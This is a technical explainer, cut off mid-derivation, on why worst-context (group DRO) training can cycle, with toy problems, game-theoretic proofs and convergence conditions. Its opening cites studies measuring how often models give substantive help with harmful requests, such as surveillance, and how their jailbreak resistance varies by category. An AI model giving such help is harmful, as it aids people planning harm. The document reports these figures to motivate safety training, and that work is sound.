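# Why training a model against its worst context can cycle instead of converge

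## The worst-context objective and four kinds of oscillation

Worst-context training aims to make a machine-learning model do as well as possible in the situation it handles worst. Ordinary training lowers the average *loss*, a measure of how badly the model did, across all the training data. Worst-context training splits the data into *contexts* (topics, user groups, types of request, separate requirements) and tries to lower the largest of their losses. This appeals to people who work on AI safety because doing badly on one dangerous subject can matter more than a good average. A well-known difficulty is that lowering the loss in one context can raise it in another, so the worst context may keep changing and training may never settle on a model.

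How often a single model helps with harmful requests can vary widely by subject. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, for help with harmful projects in seven subject areas, with 60 requests per model in each area. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave substantive help with 8% of the requests about human trafficking and 93% of those about surveillance. Its 44% average over the seven areas doesn't reveal this spread. These rates are tentative because language models did all the grading, with no human check, and the main grader was Gemma 3 27B itself. The gaps were far smaller in the closed commercial models, which Bugaud tested through GitHub's Copilot, a tool that adds its own filters. GPT-4.1 helped with 35% of the requests about surveillance and none about trafficking, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at or below 1.7% in every area.

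*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a much broader survey, also supports this. It ran 46 tests on more than 120 language models and measured the gap between each model's best and worst categories within each test. This gap averaged 16.8 points on tests of ordinary safety alignment and 47.0 points on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

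Someone also has to decide where one context ends and the next begins. In Bugaud's labour area, the open-weight models together complied with 0% of requests about exploiting migrants and 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers. Treating labour as a single context would still average over such differences.

### The objective and its game form

Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, number the contexts from 1 to $m$, and let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss in context $i$. The worst-context objective is

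$$\min_\theta \; \max_{i} \; L_i(\theta).$$

Now introduce *context weights* $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, non-negative numbers that sum to one. A weighted average of the losses can never exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the weight sits on that context. So the inner maximum over contexts is the same as a maximum over weights, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lambda} \; \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i L_i(\theta).$$

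Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this form to train image and text classifiers, and their name for the approach, group distributionally robust optimisation or *group DRO*, has stuck. The formula describes a two-player game. One player picks the model and wants the sum to be small; the other picks the weights and wants it to be large. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) spells out an asymmetry between them: the weight player always faces a linear problem, whatever the losses look like, while the model player's problem is only as easy as the losses themselves. (The same weights turn up as "multipliers" when developers write each safety requirement as a constraint.)

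Average training fits the same formula. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) treats average risk and worst-group risk as members of one family, which differ only in the weightings the second player may choose from. The objective is ordinary average training if only one fixed weighting is allowed, and the worst-context objective if every weighting is allowed.

A *saddle point* is a model and a set of weights such that neither player gains by changing alone. The usual measure of distance from one is the duality gap, which *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines, for a candidate model $\bar\theta$ and candidate weights $\bar\lambda$, as

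$$\max_{\lambda}\sum_i \lambda_i L_i(\bar\theta)\;-\;\min_{\theta}\sum_i \bar\lambda_i L_i(\theta).$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at a saddle point. It is also an upper bound on how far the model's worst loss is above the lowest achievable worst loss, so it is useful even to someone who cares only about the model.

If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped or flat, with no separate valleys) and the parameters stay within a bounded range, a saddle point exists. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a saddle point may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points. The best worst-case loss is 0.6, but for any fixed weights, the model that minimises the weighted loss has a worst-case loss of 1.0. The two formulas above still agree in this example, but no weights make the model with the best worst-case loss minimise the weighted loss, so a procedure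 that searches for such weights cannot succeed.

The objective also compares contexts by their raw losses, which can mislead. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, work with medical data in which some patients have had fewer tests than others, so even a perfect model would predict their outcomes less well. Worst-context training would focus on those patients without improving their predictions. To avoid this, they subtract from each context's loss an estimate of the lowest loss attainable there, and minimise the largest of the resulting *excess losses*. The subtraction makes no difference when the context weights are fixed, because it only shifts the objective by a constant, but it can change which context counts as worst when the weights can move.

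### Three training rules

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. A small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of context $i$ changes the loss of context $j$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_i\cdot\nabla L_j$. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the loss in $j$ goes up. How often this happens can vary between runs of one model on one dataset that differ only in their random starting point. *GRAIN* (2026) reports two such runs. In the run that failed, gradients from different groups opposed each other and nearly cancelled in 43.2% of training iterations, compared with 12.4% in the run that succeeded.

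Three rules for updating the model recur in the literature, and they behave quite differently.

The *worst-context step* finds the context $i_t$ with the largest current loss and takes one small step on it alone:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L_{i_t}(\theta_t).$$

The *weighted step* keeps a weight for every context. It adjusts the weights by the *exponentiated update*, with its own step size $\gamma$, and moves the model on the weighted loss:

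$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_i\,e^{\gamma L_i(\theta)}}{\sum_j \lambda_j\,e^{\gamma L_j(\theta)}},\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\sum_i \lambda_i\nabla L_i(\theta).$$

With two equally weighted contexts, losses of 2 and 1, and $\gamma=0.1$, one update moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to about 0.52 and 0.48. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weights would reach 0.73 and 0.27. In general, the logarithm of the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ grows by $\gamma(L_1-L_2)$ at each update, so the weights depend on the running total of past differences in loss, while the worst-context step uses only the current losses.

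Sagawa and colleagues used the exponentiated update instead of an earlier algorithm that picked the single worst group at each iteration, because they had seen that algorithm become unstable in some settings. They update the weights and then the model, whereas Konti and colleagues update the model first and change the weights only at intervals. Konti and colleagues also compute the weights from a running average of each loss, since the loss on a small batch is noisy. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines exponentiated weights with reinforcement learning of a language model.

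*Full retraining* goes all the way on the worst context before looking at the others again:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta L_{i_t}(\theta).$$

Few teams would do this literally, but a team comes fairly close if it collects failures on its model's worst topic, fine-tunes until they disappear, and only then re-runs the other tests.

### Two toy problems

Two problems, each with a single parameter $x$, show most of the behaviour that matters. Each has two contexts, A and B, and $\lambda$ is the weight on A. In the straight-line problem $x$ must lie between −1 and 1, while in the curved problem it can be any number.

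| | Straight-line problem | Curved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in context A | $1-x$ | $(x-1)^2$ |
| Loss in context B | $1+x$ | $(x+1)^2$ |
| Larger of the two losses | $1+\lvert x\rvert$ | $(1+\lvert x\rvert)^2$ |
| Weighted loss | $1+(1-2\lambda)x$ | $x^2+2(1-2\lambda)x+1$ |
| Larger loss at A's own optimum, $x=1$ | 2 | 4 |

In both problems, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 1, at $x=0$, and the saddle point is $x=0$ with $\lambda=\tfrac12$. Minimizing the average loss instead can lead to a much higher worst-case loss. If 90% of the data comes from context A, the average loss in the straight-line problem is $1-0.8x$, which is lowest at $x=1$, where the average is 0.2 but the loss in context B is 2. In the curved problem, the same data gives $x=0.8$, with an average loss of 0.36 and a loss of 3.24 in context B.

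At the correct weights, $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the weighted loss in the straight-line problem is 1 for every $x$, so minimizing it does not favor $x=0$ over $x=1$. In the curved problem, the same weights give a loss of $x^2+1$, which has its minimum at the answer, $x=0$.

### Four things called oscillation

People who report that worst-context training "oscillates" may mean any of four things. Suppose a training log records, at every step, the loss in each context, the weights if the rule uses them, and the name of the worst context. That name keeps changing in all four cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

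*Rotation* is a cycle in which the model and the weights circle the saddle point without getting closer to it. In the log, both the weights and the losses swing slowly over a wide range. With two contexts, rotation also shows up in the timing of the peaks. Because of the running total above, the weight on a context keeps growing while its loss is the larger one, so the weight peaks when the two losses are equal, well after the loss has peaked. Smaller steps make each cycle take longer but do not shrink the circle in proportion. This kind of rotation requires weights that depend on past losses, so it occurs only with the weighted step.

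Full retraining can produce a *retraining loop*, in which the logged losses jump from round to round. After each round, the context being repaired is near its own best loss, but another context's loss has risen sharply. One or more rounds later, the original failure returns. Lowering the step size doesn't help, because the rule runs each repair to completion regardless.

Something similar happens outside weight training. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a system that improves an AI agent by adding written patches to its instructions. One patch turned 57 failing tasks into passes and 21 passing tasks into failures; another fixed 26 and broke 46. Net accuracy levelled off, and the system kept proposing patches that overlapped with earlier ones. This suggests a loop but doesn't establish one, because in a loop the same tasks would break, recover and break again.

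*Chatter* is rapid switching between nearly tied contexts close to the optimum. The worst loss stays in a narrow band just above its best value, and halving the step size roughly halves the band. Chatter looks alarming in a log that records only the name of the worst context, because the name may change at almost every step. In the straight-line problem, $x=0.01$ and $x=-0.01$ have different worst contexts but the same worst loss, 1.01. Such ties are normal at a good solution. If one context were strictly worse than all the others, a small enough step could lower its loss before any other overtook it, unless that loss was already at a minimum. Frequent switching is therefore, if anything, weak evidence that training has made progress.

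The last of the four is *measurement noise*, in which the measured order of the contexts changes while their true order stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 12% of requests in one context and 10% in another. A tester who tries 100 requests in each will see the order reversed in roughly three comparisons out of ten. With 2,000 requests in each, that falls to about one in fifty. The problem grows with the number of contexts. If 20 contexts all have a true failure rate of 10%, and the tester tries 100 requests in each, the worst will typically show a rate of around 16%, and which one it is will change from test to test. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) makes this point about reported gains in worst-group accuracy, which need to be compared with what chance alone would produce because picking the worst group is itself a selection.

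Noise is the easiest of the four to check for. One can stop training and measure the same model again on fresh data. If the worst context still changes, the training rule is not the cause. Developers sometimes separate noise from real change in published results. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a drop in the hate category relative to the previous model, in tests that combine text with images, was not statistically significant.

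Smoothing the losses over time also reduces noise, but it adds a delay. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) smooths the losses before identifying the worst data source. In one of the paper's runs, a set of puzzles on which the model had been doing better became the weaker of two sources partway through training, because the other source improved faster. A single lasting crossover like that is a real change in the worst context, but it isn't an oscillation. Real logs can contain several kinds of oscillation at once, such as a slow rotation with noise on top.

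### Which model comes out of training

Whether an oscillation does harm depends partly on which model the developer keeps. If training produces $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, the *last iterate* is $\theta_T$, the model after the final update, which developers normally deploy. The *averaged model* is a single model with parameters $\frac1T\sum_t\theta_t$. A *random mixture* stores the models and picks one at random for each use.

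The last iterate, the averaged model and the random mixture can have quite different losses in the toy problems. If training has visited only $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and stopped at $x=-1$, the last iterate has a worst loss of 4 in the curved problem. The averaged model sits at $x=0$ and has a worst loss of 1. The random mixture has an expected loss of 2 in each context, since the loss is 0 half the time and 4 the other half. In the straight-line problem the three figures are 2, 1 and 1. A low expected loss is little reassurance where a single failure is serious, because a user in context B who draws $x=1$ still gets the full loss of 4 in the curved problem.

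Proofs often cover a different one of these three from the one used in practice. Sagawa and colleagues prove convergence for the averaged model, assuming convex losses. Zang and colleagues prove a bound for a weighted average of the models produced during training, but report accuracy for the final checkpoint.

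## Proofs that the updates can go in circles

Rotation and the retraining loop both have short proofs on the toy problems. Published theorems extend the first to a wide class of games.

### The straight-line problem by hand

Let $u=\lambda-\tfrac12$, so that $u$ is zero when the two contexts have equal weight. The weighted loss is then $1-2ux$. Suppose that the model takes plain gradient steps of size $h$ downhill, that the weights take steps of the same size uphill, and that both use the values from before the step. These are *simultaneous* updates:

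$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2hu_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-2hx_t.$$

(Near the saddle point the exponentiated update does almost the same thing, with $\gamma=4h$.) Square both equations and add them, and the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2+u_{t+1}^2=(1+4h^2)\,(x_t^2+u_t^2).$$

So every step multiplies the distance from the saddle point by $\sqrt{1+4h^2}$, wherever the run starts. At $h=0.1$ that is about 2% growth per step, and the distance doubles in about 35 steps. Each step also turns the point $(x,u)$ through about 11 degrees, so a full lap takes about 32 steps. Here is a run that starts at $x=0.2$ with equal weights:

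| Step | $x$ | Weight on A | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| 8 | −0.002 | 0.266 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| 16 | −0.274 | 0.505 | 1.274 | 0.726 |
| 24 | 0.008 | 0.820 | 0.992 | 1.008 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.487 | 0.626 | 1.374 |

At step 8 the model is almost exactly right. But B has been the worse context until then, so its weight has grown to 0.73, and the next update pushes $x$ past zero. The same then happens in the other direction with A. A developer who happened to stop at step 8 would have a nearly perfect model, but by step 32 the model is worse than it was at the start.

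Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. At $h=0.01$, a lap takes about 314 steps and adds 6.5% to the distance from the saddle point, compared with 87% per lap at $h=0.1$. Shrinking the steps fast enough during the run limits the total growth, but no schedule can bring the run closer to the saddle point, because each step multiplies the distance by a factor greater than 1 for any $h$.

The growth can't continue forever, because the weights must stay between 0 and 1. In the run above, the weight on A reaches 1 at step 54. What happens next depends on how the program enforces the bounds. If it clips each value to the nearest allowed one, the run settles into a permanent loop of about 35 steps. In each loop, the weight on A goes from 0 to 1 and back, and the worst loss rises to about 1.58 twice.

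The other option is for each side to keep an unclipped running total of its gradients and clip only the value it uses. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) studies this kind of learning in games with two options per side, including the straight-line problem. It proves that both sides are strictly inside their bounds at the same time on only finitely many steps. This makes the outcome worse in the toy problem, because the weights must pass through the middle to cross from one bound to the other, and eventually they can do that only while $x$ is at 1 or −1, where the worst loss is 2.

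### Why imaginary eigenvalues mean rotation

With many parameters and many contexts, the same calculation needs matrices. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, analysed games of the form $\min_\theta\max_\varphi\,\theta^\top A\varphi$, where the matrix $A$ describes how the two sides' choices interact. If $\theta$ and $\varphi$ measure displacement from the saddle point, a simultaneous step of size $\eta$ is

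$$\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \varphi\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow(I+\eta M)\begin{pmatrix}\theta\\ \varphi\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&-A\\ A^\top&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two off-diagonal blocks have opposite signs because one side's loss is the other side's gain. This makes $M$ antisymmetric, so $z^\top Mz=0$ for every displacement $z$. The motion is therefore always at right angles to the line back to the saddle point and has no inward component.

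The eigenvalues of $M$ show the same fact. Because $M$ is antisymmetric, its non-zero eigenvalues come in imaginary pairs $\pm i\sigma$, one pair for each non-zero singular value $\sigma$ of $A$ (a measure of how strongly $A$ couples one direction in $\theta$ to one in $\varphi$). A negative real eigenvalue would mean approach along a fixed direction, and a positive one would mean escape, but $M$ has neither. In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, the component along each of these eigenvectors is multiplied by $e^{\pm i\sigma t}$, which has size 1 and an angle that changes steadily, so the component rotates without growing or shrinking. A finite step multiplies the component by $1\pm i\eta\sigma$ instead, which rotates it and stretches it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2\sigma^2}$. The straight-line problem has $\sigma=2$, which gives the factor found by hand.

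Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) describe the difference geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. Continuous-time play follows a circle around the saddle point. A finite step follows the tangent to that circle, so it ends outside the circle.

Each singular value corresponds to rotation in its own plane at its own speed. A training log with several tied contexts can therefore mix several frequencies and look irregular, even though the motion is pure rotation. Curvature in the losses adds real parts to the eigenvalues, which can damp the motion.

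### Recurrence in continuous time

A theorem in Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, covers exponentiated weights and many other rules at once, in continuous time. Each side has a finite list of options and keeps a running total $y$ of what each option would have earned. It then plays the probabilities

$$p=\arg\max_{p}\;\{\langle y,p\rangle-R(p)\},$$

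where the *regulariser* $R$ is a penalty that stops the choice from jumping to whichever option is ahead. An entropy penalty gives the continuous-time version of the exponentiated update, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of projected gradient learning.

The theorem concerns two-player zero-sum games with an *interior equilibrium*, where both sides give every option a positive probability. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. The proof assumes that the game never changes, that each side sees its exact expected payoffs, and that the regularisers are continuous, strictly convex and smooth away from the bounds. The two sides may use different regularisers.

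In worst-context training, the weight side's options are the contexts. The model side fits less naturally, because its options have to be a finite list of fixed models that it mixes. The straight-line problem still fits, since any $x$ between −1 and 1 has the same losses as some mixture of $x=1$ and $x=-1$.

The proof rests on two facts. One is that a certain quantity stays constant. In the straight-line problem with entropy penalties on both sides, it is equivalent to

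$$(1-x^2)(1-4u^2).$$

This product equals 1 at the saddle point and 0 at any bound, so a run that starts anywhere else can never reach either. For instance, if a run starts at $x=0.5$ with equal weights, the product stays at 0.75, so the weight on A swings between 0.25 and 0.75 forever and the worst loss swings between 1 and 1.5.

The general version, with $p_i^*$ for side $i$'s equilibrium probabilities and $R_i^*$ for the convex conjugate of its regulariser (the maximum value reached in the formula for $p$ above), is

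$$G(y)=\sum_i\big[R_i^*(y_i)-\langle y_i,p_i^*\rangle\big].$$

Its rate of change is the sum, over both sides, of each side's current payoff minus the payoff it would get by playing its equilibrium probabilities against the other side's current ones. This sum is always zero. The current payoffs cancel because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium payoffs cancel because, at an interior equilibrium, each side's probabilities make the other side's options equally good.

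Second, the motion preserves volume if one tracks the differences between the running totals, because the payoff of a side's options depends only on what the other side is doing. A small ball of starting points therefore keeps its volume as it moves, and the conserved quantity keeps it inside a bounded region. That region has no room for endless separate copies of the ball, so the copies at two different times must overlap. Tracing both back in time shows that some trajectories return to the original ball. Henri Poincaré proved the general form of this argument in 1890. It doesn't limit how long the return takes.

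Many worst-context problems have no interior equilibrium, because some contexts are easy and carry no weight at the optimum. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that in this case play converges towards the options used in at least one equilibrium and keeps moving among them. The easy contexts therefore drop out of the cycle. If the only equilibrium has a single option on each side, play converges to it.

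Regret, the usual measure for these learning rules, is how much worse a side did, on average, than its best fixed choice in hindsight. In the same continuous-time setting, it shrinks very quickly, in proportion to $1/t$, whether or not play cycles, so it can't be used to detect cycling.

### Multiplicative weights drift to the boundary

Game theorists usually call the exponentiated update *multiplicative weights*. With finite steps, it no longer keeps $G$ constant. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that when both sides use this update in a game with an interior equilibrium, play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some probability is zero. The result holds even if the two sides use different step sizes, decreasing step sizes or different regularisers.

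Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, describe the update in a way that makes the reason easy to see. In terms of the running totals, the conserved quantity is a convex function, shaped like a bowl, and continuous-time play follows one of its level curves. A finite step leaves the curve along a tangent. A bowl lies on or above all of its tangents, so the step can't end lower than it began and normally ends higher. (They show that the optimistic version of the update, which adds a correction, moves down the bowl instead.)

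Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently proved the drift for constant steps and calculated its size. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and step sizes $\varepsilon_i$ of at most 1/4, a suitably scaled version of the conserved quantity rises at each step by an amount between

$$\tfrac14\sum_i \frac{V_i}{\varepsilon_i}\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_i \frac{V_i}{\varepsilon_i},$$

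where $V_i$ is the variance, over player $i$'s options, of $e^{\varepsilon_i\times\text{payoff}}-1$. Away from the boundary, these variances are all zero only at an equilibrium. A run that stayed clear of the boundary would therefore gain at least some fixed amount at every step, and the quantity would grow past any limit. But it can only do that near the boundary, which is a contradiction. So for any threshold, however small, there comes a time after which some probability is always below it.

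The probability that approaches zero needn't be the same one each time. Cheung shows that if the equilibrium is unique and interior, and the steps are small enough, at least two probabilities fall below every positive threshold infinitely often and also climb back above a fixed level infinitely often. A context's weight can't become negligible and stay that way, because the long-run average payoff would then effectively have to match the value of the game without that context. The average must also match the full game's value to within about twice the step size. For small steps it can't do both, because removing any option from a game with a unique interior equilibrium changes the game's value.

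A tiny weight matters in practice because it takes many updates to recover. Suppose one of two contexts has a weight of one in a million when its loss becomes the larger one. The logarithm of the ratio between the weights has to change by 13.8 before the weights are equal again. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a loss difference of 2, the largest possible in the straight-line problem, it changes by 0.2 per update. So the worst context has less than half of the weight for about 69 updates.

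Bailey and colleagues cite earlier work showing that simultaneous updates are also chaotic in the formal sense. Tiny differences between two runs grow exponentially, so the runs may stop at quite different points of the cycle.

### Taking turns

All of the finite steps so far were simultaneous. Many programs, including Sagawa and colleagues' version of group DRO, instead update one side and then let the other respond to the new value. In the straight-line problem, with the model moving first, the *alternating* version is

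$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2hu_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-2hx_{t+1}.$$

The only difference is the subscript on the last $x$, but it removes the outward drift completely. Bailey and colleagues proved that alternating gradient steps in games of this form conserve a slightly modified energy, which in the toy problem is

$$x^2+u^2+2hxu.$$

For $h$ below 1, the points with a given energy form an ellipse, and the run stays on it forever. If the run again starts from $x=0.2$ with equal weights and $h=0.1$, its distance from the saddle point stays between 0.190 and 0.211. In the general game, the orbits stay bounded if $\sqrt{\eta_1\eta_2}$, the geometric mean of the two step sizes, is below 2 divided by the largest singular value of $A$.

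Updating one side alone slides every point parallel to one axis, by a distance that depends only on the other coordinate, which changes a region's shape but not its area. A simultaneous step at $h=0.1$, by contrast, enlarges areas by 4%. Because alternating steps preserve volume and keep orbits bounded, Poincaré's theorem applies to them directly, and play returns near its starting point infinitely often. Bailey and colleagues also prove that play stays at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium. So taking turns prevents the spiral but doesn't make training converge, and the last iterate still depends on when training stops.

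There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this result. First, it covers gradient steps with no bounds on either side, whereas group DRO normally uses exponentiated weights. Bailey and colleagues think their method of proof may extend to other geometries. Second, many neural-network optimisers use momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous move to the current one. In Gidel and colleagues' experiments on a one-dimensional game, any positive momentum made alternating updates diverge, and they conjecture that this holds generally. Negative momentum had the opposite effect, and they proved that alternating updates with small enough steps converge when momentum is −½ on one side and zero on the other.

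### The retraining loop

Full retraining uses no weights, so none of the theory above applies to it. In the curved problem, training on context A alone gives $x=1$, retraining on B gives $x=-1$, and the next round goes back to $x=1$. The worst loss is 4 after every round. Starting close to the best model, $x=0$, doesn't prevent the cycle. At $x=0.01$ the worst loss is 1.02, and one round of retraining raises it to 4.

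This extends to any number of contexts if retraining on a given context always produces the same model. The current worst context determines the next model, and that model determines the next worst context. With $m$ contexts, one must recur within $m$ rounds, and the sequence repeats from then on.

The sequence can repeat harmlessly only when a context is still the worst after retraining has minimized its loss. The model is then optimal for the worst-context objective, because no other model could do better in that context. So full retraining either reaches a best model exactly or loops forever.

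Stopping each repair early does help. Suppose that each round moves $x$ only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the worst context's optimum. In the curved problem, the model ends up hopping between $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ and its negative:

| Fraction of each repair completed | Model hops between | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| All | ±1 | 4 |
| Half | ±0.333 | 1.78 |
| One tenth | ±0.053 | 1.11 |

This kind of partial repair is a worst-context gradient step with $\eta=\alpha/2$, so the last row is ordinary chatter. In this problem, the retraining loop and chatter are at opposite ends of the range of step sizes.

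### What the theorems assume

The theorems on rotation and drift assume exact gradients, but neural-network training estimates gradients from small batches of data. When losses are linear, the noise in these estimates drives training away from equilibrium on average instead of helping it settle. In *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) added random noise to continuous-time play in a game like the straight-line problem but without its bounds. The regular cycle disappeared, and the average squared distance from equilibrium grew without limit. The expected time to get any closer to equilibrium than the starting point was infinite. They also proved that play drifts outward on average when it moves in finite steps of constant size.

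In the toy problem with simultaneous updates and $h=0.1$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each gradient adds 0.02 to the average squared distance at each step. At a distance of 0.2, the tangent effect adds only 0.0016.

Noise has a similar effect on probabilities. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos proved in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) that in any finite game, at any noise level, each player's continuous-time play comes arbitrarily close to a single option in finite time and keeps returning close to some single option. For context weights, this would mean that nearly all the weight sometimes lands on one context, even when several are equally bad.

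The second assumption is that the losses are linear in the model's choice. A network's loss is not linear in its parameters, and training a network is not a choice from a finite list of fixed models. If there is no saddle point, play also has no equilibrium to circle. Lotidis and colleagues found that noisy play stays concentrated near the equilibrium in *strongly monotone* games, which have enough curvature on both sides. Worst-context training with convex, curved losses falls between their two cases, because only the model's side has curvature. They expect play in such mixed games to wander in the flat directions while the curved ones pull it towards equilibrium, but they leave the proof to future work.

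The theorems also assume a fixed game. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) let the payoffs change over time. Continuous-time play still returns near its starting point if the payoffs repeat with a fixed period and the equilibrium never moves, although the time-average of play may then differ from the equilibrium. They show that recurrence can fail without these two conditions. Training runs often violate both, for example when developers add new contexts partway through or a language model generates its own training data.

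## Conditions under which training settles

The cycles described so far came from losses without curvature or from repairs carried to completion. Training often settles without a special remedy when the loss has curvature or the repairs are only partial.

### Curvature

In the curved problem the weighted loss is $1+x^2-4ux$, where $u=\lambda-\tfrac12$ as before. The $x^2$ term adds a pull towards $x=0$ that doesn't depend on the weights. Simultaneous steps of size $h$ are now

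$$x_{t+1}=(1-2h)x_t+4hu_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=u_t-4hx_t.$$

The squared distance from the saddle point no longer changes by the same factor everywhere, but a slightly tilted version of it does. Let $E=x^2+u^2-\tfrac12xu$, which always lies between 0.75 and 1.25 times the squared distance. Substituting the update gives

$$E_{t+1}=(1-2h+16h^2)\,E_t.$$

The $16h^2$ term is the tangent effect that pushed training outwards in the straight-line problem, and the $-2h$ term comes from the curvature. The curvature term outweighs the tangent term when $h$ is below 1/8.

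| Step size $h$ | Factor on $E$ | Average change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.982 | shrinks 0.9% |
| 1/16 | 0.938 | shrinks 3.2% (the fastest) |
| 0.1 | 0.960 | shrinks 2.0% |
| 1/8 | 1 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.240 | grows 11% |

The model still circles as it converges. At $h=0.1$, a run that starts with equal weights swings from $x=0.2$ to −0.179 at step 7 and back to only 0.152 at step 15. At $h=0.2$, the run spirals outwards until the weights hit their bounds. If the program clips them there, the run settles into a loop of eight steps, and the worst loss reaches about 2.48 twice in each loop. So curvature prevents permanent rotation only if the steps are small enough, and no step size was small enough in the straight-line problem.

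More generally, suppose the curved part of the loss is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$ and the coupling term is $-\sigma ux$. If $\alpha<2\sigma$, the step $h$ must be smaller than $\alpha/\sigma^2$, so doubling the coupling cuts the largest safe step to a quarter. *Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method* (Zamani, Abbaszadehpeivasti and de Klerk, 2022) gives a similar dependence when both sides have curvature. It permits steps up to $2\mu/(\mu L+L_{xy}^2)$, where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature and $L_{xy}$ is the strength of the coupling. That result doesn't cover worst-context training directly, because the weights enter the loss linearly and so have no curvature.

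Taking turns, so that the weights respond to the model's new value, helps much more here than it did in the straight-line problem. The factor multiplying the squared size of the swings at each step falls to $1-2h$, and training converges for any $h$ below about 0.39. At $h=0.1$ the distance shrinks by about 11% a step on average, instead of 2%.

Du and Hu (2018), in *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems*, proved a general theorem for simultaneous steps when only one side has curvature. With the model as the curved side, and $\varphi$ for the weights, their objective is

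$$\min_\theta\max_\varphi\; g(\theta)+\theta^\top B\varphi-f(\varphi).$$

The theorem has three conditions:

- $g$ is smooth and *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount $\alpha$ in every direction. Smoothness means that its curvature is also at most some fixed $\beta$.
- $f$ is smooth and convex. It may be linear or zero, so the weights need no curvature.
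- $B$ has full column rank, so any change in the weights changes the gradient that the model sees.

Under these conditions and with suitable step sizes, the last iterates of the model and the weights converge to the saddle point at a geometric rate, without averaging.

The curved problem fits the theorem, with $g(x)=x^2+1$. A larger set of contexts fits only if the losses share a curved part and differ only by linear terms. Since the weights sum to one, $m$ contexts have $m-1$ free weights, so the rank condition requires at least $m-1$ parameters and no redundant contexts. The theorem also places no bounds on the weights, but context weights can't be negative.

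When $f$ is linear, Du and Hu's bound on the shrinkage per step is

$$1-C\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^3\left(\frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^4,$$

where $C$ is a constant and the $\sigma$s are the smallest and largest singular values of $B$. If one is a tenth of the other, the bound allows for 10,000 times as many steps as when they are equal. Contexts that pull the model in nearly the same direction could therefore make convergence very slow, although the bound may be pessimistic.

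The recommended step sizes are very unequal. In the curved problem they are ½ for the model and 1/48 for the weights, so each step takes the model to the minimum of the current weighted loss, while the weights change slowly. The eigenvalues of this update are 0.79 and 0.21. Both are real, so the circling disappears, and the distance eventually shrinks by 21% a step. Circling in the curved problem therefore depends on the weights changing quickly compared with the model.

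*Linear Convergence of a Unified Primal--Dual Algorithm for Convex--Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2025) replaces strong convexity with a weaker condition on how fast the objective grows away from its solutions, but it uses an accelerated method instead of plain steps. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, but a penalty on the squared size of the parameters adds curvature. In the straight-line problem, a penalty of $0.05x^2$ would make simultaneous steps converge for step sizes $h$ below 0.025. The penalty doesn't move the optimum in this problem, because the best model is already at $x=0$, but in general it would.

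### Small steps on the worst context

The worst-context step is ordinary descent on a single function, the largest loss:

$$F(\theta)=\max_i L_i(\theta).$$

If every $L_i$ is convex, so is $F$. It has kinks where contexts tie for worst, and at a kink the method may use the gradient of any tied $L_i$. This is the *subgradient method*.

Let $\theta^*$ be a best model and $G$ the largest gradient size. Expanding the square and using convexity gives

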